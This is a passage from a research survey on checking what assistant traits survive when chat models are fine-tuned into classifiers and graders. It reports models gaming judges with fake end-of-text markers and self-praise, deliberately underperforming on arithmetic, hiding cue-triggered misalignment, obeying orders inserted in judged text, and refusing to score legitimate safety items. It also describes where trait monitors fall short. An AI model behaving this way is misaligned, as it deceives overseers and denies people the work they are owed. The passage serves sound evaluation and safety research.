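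Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction works for covertly harmful data, such as insecure code, but can do harm when the data is openly bad. Nadaf's result counts against the second claim, because removing a persona subspace during training on risky financial advice eliminated the misalignment. However, subtracting a fixed vector and deleting a component are different operations, and neither study compared them on the same data. For now, mixing in ordinary assistant answers is the safer choice, since it sharply reduced misalignment on all four datasets Kaczér and colleagues used and doesn't depend on finding the right direction.

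## How can a builder check what is left, and what should be kept?

A builder has good reason to keep instruction following in most auxiliary models that write text, and to remove refusals that stop the model from judging harmful material. Whether the rest of the assistant's character is worth keeping is less clear, because few researchers have measured what it adds to a classifier or grader. An accuracy score and a standard safety test aren't enough to check the fine-tuned model, since some changes appear only when a prompt resembles the training data.

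### Reasons to keep the assistant

A model that still follows its prompt can apply a new policy without retraining and can explain its verdicts, which detectors built on a frozen chat model can't do. It may also handle unforeseen cases better. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether to allow an AI agent's action. On unfamiliar cases, hand-written rules were right 48% of the time, while a general language model was right about 84% to 85% of the time and blocked almost no safe actions. On familiar cases, the model did not beat the rules. These figures support keeping a broad ability to interpret text, but they don't include a comparison with a fine-tuned classifier or show that the assistant's manner or values help.

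### Reasons to remove it

When a model judges text that contains instructions, its tendency to respond to them becomes a weakness. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) presents this as a trade-off, because limiting what can influence the model also limits what it can help people discover. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that some models trained to please a judge learned to write text aimed at it, including fake end-of-text markers and praise for their own answers.

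An assistant may also refuse to label harmful material. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used a commercial model as a judge to score answers in Brazilian Portuguese. The judge refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions in one benchmark. The provider's interface reported these refusals as normal responses, not errors, so the questions dropped out of the average unnoticed, and the team had to correct eight earlier reports. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), the judge declined 34 of 800 cases (4.25%), which the researchers then labelled by hand. Omitting such cases could bias a result, because they are unlikely to be a random sample. In both projects the refusals came from a safety layer around the judge, so retraining the judge's weights might not have removed them.

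A third worry is that a judge may share the faults of the model it assesses. *SomaliBench Eval* warns that its judge may have learned the same safety habits as the models it grades. Menezes and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than people did. By contrast, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used three judges from different developers to grade 20 models on mental-health conversations, and found that their apparent preference for their own answers fell within the margin of error once scores were corrected for each judge's strictness. The three judges also ranked the models almost identically, but they would do so whether they were all right or all made the same mistakes.

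### Removing only the refusals

In *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model used to give feedback under a custom safety policy should follow instructions but not refuse. They trained the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary assistant data. They then trained it again after deleting the examples where the assistant refused and adding pairs that marked a refusal as the worse answer.

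In a test of judgement, each model had to pick the better reply in 196 pairs where the more helpful reply was also the harmful one. Guessing would get 50%.

| Model | Refusal rate | IFEval | Picked the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant training | 53.0% | 49.4% | 30.1% |
| Refusals filtered out of the training data | 15.1% | 47.7% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary assistant, then trained to comply with harmful requests | 21.6% | 34.0% | 52.6% |
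| Llama Guard 3 | Not tested | Not tested | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 19.4% |

GPT-4o picked the safer reply about four times in five, so it seems to have applied its own values instead of answering the question. Among the models Ko and colleagues trained, those that refused less often tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.93 between refusal rate and score). But the harmful reply was the right answer in every pair, so a judge that always picked the harmful reply would have scored 100%. A fairer test would add pairs in which the safer reply is also the more helpful one.

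The third row of the table matters most to a builder who starts from a finished chat model. Training that model to comply removed most of its refusals but also lowered its scores by 15 points on IFEval and 40 on school mathematics. Filtering the data before assistant training avoided nearly all of that damage, but few builders train their own assistant from a pretrained model.

Training away refusals can also change a model's character. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined five existing models that developers had modified to comply with every request. Jinx, a modified Qwen3-32B, suggested crimes and expressed a wish for world domination in reply to harmless questions. A modified Claude Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and those usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. A modified Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and both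 it and Jinx often expressed regret after complying. Most of the five models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. A model with that fault would be no better at grading under a strict policy than an ordinary assistant is under a permissive one.

Training three chat models to comply with harmful requests reproduced many of these problems, while training on the same amount of benign data did not. The problems shrank when the training also taught a coherent character, using a written account of why the model complies and questions about that account. Even then, the models tended to agree with deluded users, and some versions deliberately did badly on arithmetic when told that a high score would get in the way of their goal. The tests covered chat, not grading, but they suggest that a builder who removes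 refusals should replace them with something, such as a coherent character.

### A before-and-after test

The most informative test runs the original chat model and the fine-tuned one on the same prompts with the same settings, and compares their responses item by item. The builder can also train a third model on the fine-tuning prompts, with ordinary assistant replies in place of the labels. Any change this model shares with the fine-tuned one probably comes from further training in general, not from the labels.

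| Part of the test | What to compare | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Written benchmarks | Full answers to prompts such as those in IFEval | Lost control of format, length and content, which multiple choice can miss |
| Changed criteria | Verdicts before and after a real change to the policy or marking scheme | A model that has stopped reading its criteria |
| Instructions in the judged text | Verdicts on the same text with and without an inserted order | A model that obeys what it should judge |
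| Open questions about self and values | Free answers, scored for several separate traits | A changed character or self-description |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, harmless requests, and harmful material to label | Lost refusals, excessive refusals, and refusals to do the job |

To test whether a model follows changed criteria, a builder needs a legitimate change with a known right answer. The harsh preambles given to fine-tuned exam graders didn't provide one.

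Judges also vary when nothing has changed. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under one wording of the instructions and twice under another that asked for the same thing. The effect of the wording is then

$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}},$$

where $A_{\text{repeated}}$ is how often the judge agreed with itself on an identical prompt and $A_{\text{reworded}}$ is how often it agreed across the two wordings. If a judge agrees with itself 96% of the time on identical prompts and 91% across wordings, rewording costs five points. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges gave a rating from one to five. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference when self-agreement is below 90%, because a very noisy judge has little agreement left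 to lose and can look stable. They also record refusals separately from unreadable output, which a before-and-after test should do too.

Inserted instructions need a control as well. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding a single harmless, irrelevant document to the input could flip the verdicts of guard models. A builder should therefore insert neutral text of the same length into a second copy of each item and calculate

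$$I = f_{\text{order}} - f_{\text{neutral}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of verdicts that move to the one the inserted order demands. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the original model has shares of 12% and 5%, and the fine-tuned model 30% and 24%. $I$ has gone from 7 points to 6, so the model has become much easier to disturb but no more obedient to the text it judges. Without the control, the rise from 12% to 30% would look like obedience.

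A single misalignment rate isn't enough for the open questions. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same rate on the eight standard questions could differ greatly in which bad behaviours had increased. Their benchmark uses two judges from different developers and measures coherence, general ability and refusals separately. Separate measures matter for a classifier, which may answer "What do you care about?" with "safe" because it has lost some of its instruction following, not because it has new values.

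Tests for harmful conduct can also miss a change in tone. In one evaluation from *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a user mentions a bereavement or a breakup and then asks about something unrelated. The original chat models almost always expressed sympathy, while many of the modified ones just answered the question. That change would matter in a model that writes feedback to students, but hardly at all in one that only labels posts.

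### Why ordinary questions can miss a change

A model can give normal answers to every standard question and still behave badly when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that this can happen with several of the usual remedies for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then asked the standard questions with and without a cue from the training data. For the models trained on code, one cue was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string.

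| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples | Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A teacher's request | Near 0% | 7.1% |

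Diluting the insecure code with other data hid the problem much more than it reduced it. With the cue, the rate was 25.0% when insecure code made up 90% of the data, and only slightly lower when it made up 20%. Later training on ordinary chat reduced the rate much more, though not to the original model's zero.

The last row qualifies the security-course control by Betley and colleagues, because in GPT-4.1 the innocent reason for the code had become a cue for misaligned answers. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the teacher's request, so the request alone didn't cause the effect.

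Inoculation prompting had a similar side effect. GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called it evil, and it then gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one that described it as a direct and honest assistant. Training on the model's own outputs helped only partly. In an experiment with false trivia answers, a model trained this way still gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's outputs.

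These results are also relevant to mixing in ordinary assistant answers, which worked well in the tests by Kaczér and colleagues. The low rates of misalignment they found on general questions don't rule out misalignment that depends on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues still consider such remedies useful, as long as developers don't treat the absence of misalignment on standard questions as proof that it is gone.

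A cue can also enter the training data by accident. In a small follow-up in 2026, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 of the ordinary chat examples from the original study, as a control that was expected to behave well. The model's chat template had added a system message naming Qwen and its maker, Alibaba Cloud, to every example. After training, the model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with the full message and 2.1% of the time without the sentence naming Qwen and Alibaba Cloud. Before this training, it gave none in either case. Two further training runs showed the same pattern.

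The follow-up is weaker evidence than the original study. Nearly all of the difference came from 18 questions the researcher wrote, rather than the eight standard ones. The naming sentence also made answers less coherent, and the gap shrank from 2.9 to 1.7 points when incoherent answers were counted. The data may not have been entirely harmless either, since earlier turns in some conversations came from an older dataset with some bad replies.

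A classifier or grader usually works in the same context it was trained in, so testing its character only in a blank chat window leaves out the cues present in everyday use. The builder should therefore ask the open questions in at least two settings: the ordinary chat layout, and the model's own layout with its usual system message, policy and output format. In the second setting the model may return only a label, so the builder may need to keep the surrounding text and change only the final request.

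### Traces in the activations

An internal check can reveal a change without the builder having to guess the right question. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

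$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\big).$$

They then interpret this vector with two methods. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt and records which words the model predicts. The other method uses it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope produced words such as "culinary". When they steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking a cake.

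The team tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained on false facts, bad advice, a preference for cats or the word game Taboo. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned. With the activation results and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. Without the activation results, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

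The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. In one small model, the added text also weakened the false facts that the model was supposed to learn. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

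Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. A tool that finds a secret in one of them may be picking up an unusually strong signal. Activation oracles were tested on narrowly trained Taboo models, so their success rates may be too optimistic for ordinary chat models. This concern matters less for auxiliary models, since many of them are trained on one kind of example. But none of the 33 models was a classifier or grader, and a trace only shows what a model was trained on, not whether its character got worse.

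### Watching traits during training

To check character more directly, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits while training four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model system prompts that expressed it or its opposite, and took the difference in average activations as the trait's direction $d_t$. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured the drift

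$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{now}} - \bar h_{\text{original}})\cdot d_t.$$

A builder can reasonably keep the original directions throughout, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona directions from early in pretraining still worked on later versions of a model, even when their cosine similarity with the final direction was only about 0.3.

A separate predictor for each model used the seven numbers to estimate the rate of misaligned answers and raised an alarm when the estimate exceeded 6%. On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to fit them, the predictors missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. Using a single "evil" direction missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones, while using training loss missed 47% of the dangerous ones.

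Harmless training can also move a model a long way along these directions. In a matched experiment on sports advice, training on good answers moved Llama 72% as far as training on dangerous ones. But the pattern across the seven traits was different, and the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high, so the size of the drift alone would have been misleading.

The alarm came before the behavioural test crossed the threshold in only four of 24 dangerous runs. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Its main advantage is that each check takes fewer resources, since it needs no written answers or judge. But the builder must first train some models badly on purpose to calibrate the predictor. The predictor also missed over 21% of dangerous checkpoints when the builder trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and it failed on models that were already misaligned at the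 start.

The predictor learns to estimate how a model will answer the standard questions without any special cue, so it could well miss conditional misalignment. Trait directions can also respond to something other than the harm being monitored, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found with false facts. And a model could lose its ability to follow a format while barely changing on any of the seven traits. A builder can use the monitor to decide when to run the full before-and-after test, but shouldn't skip the test just because the monitor shows no warning.
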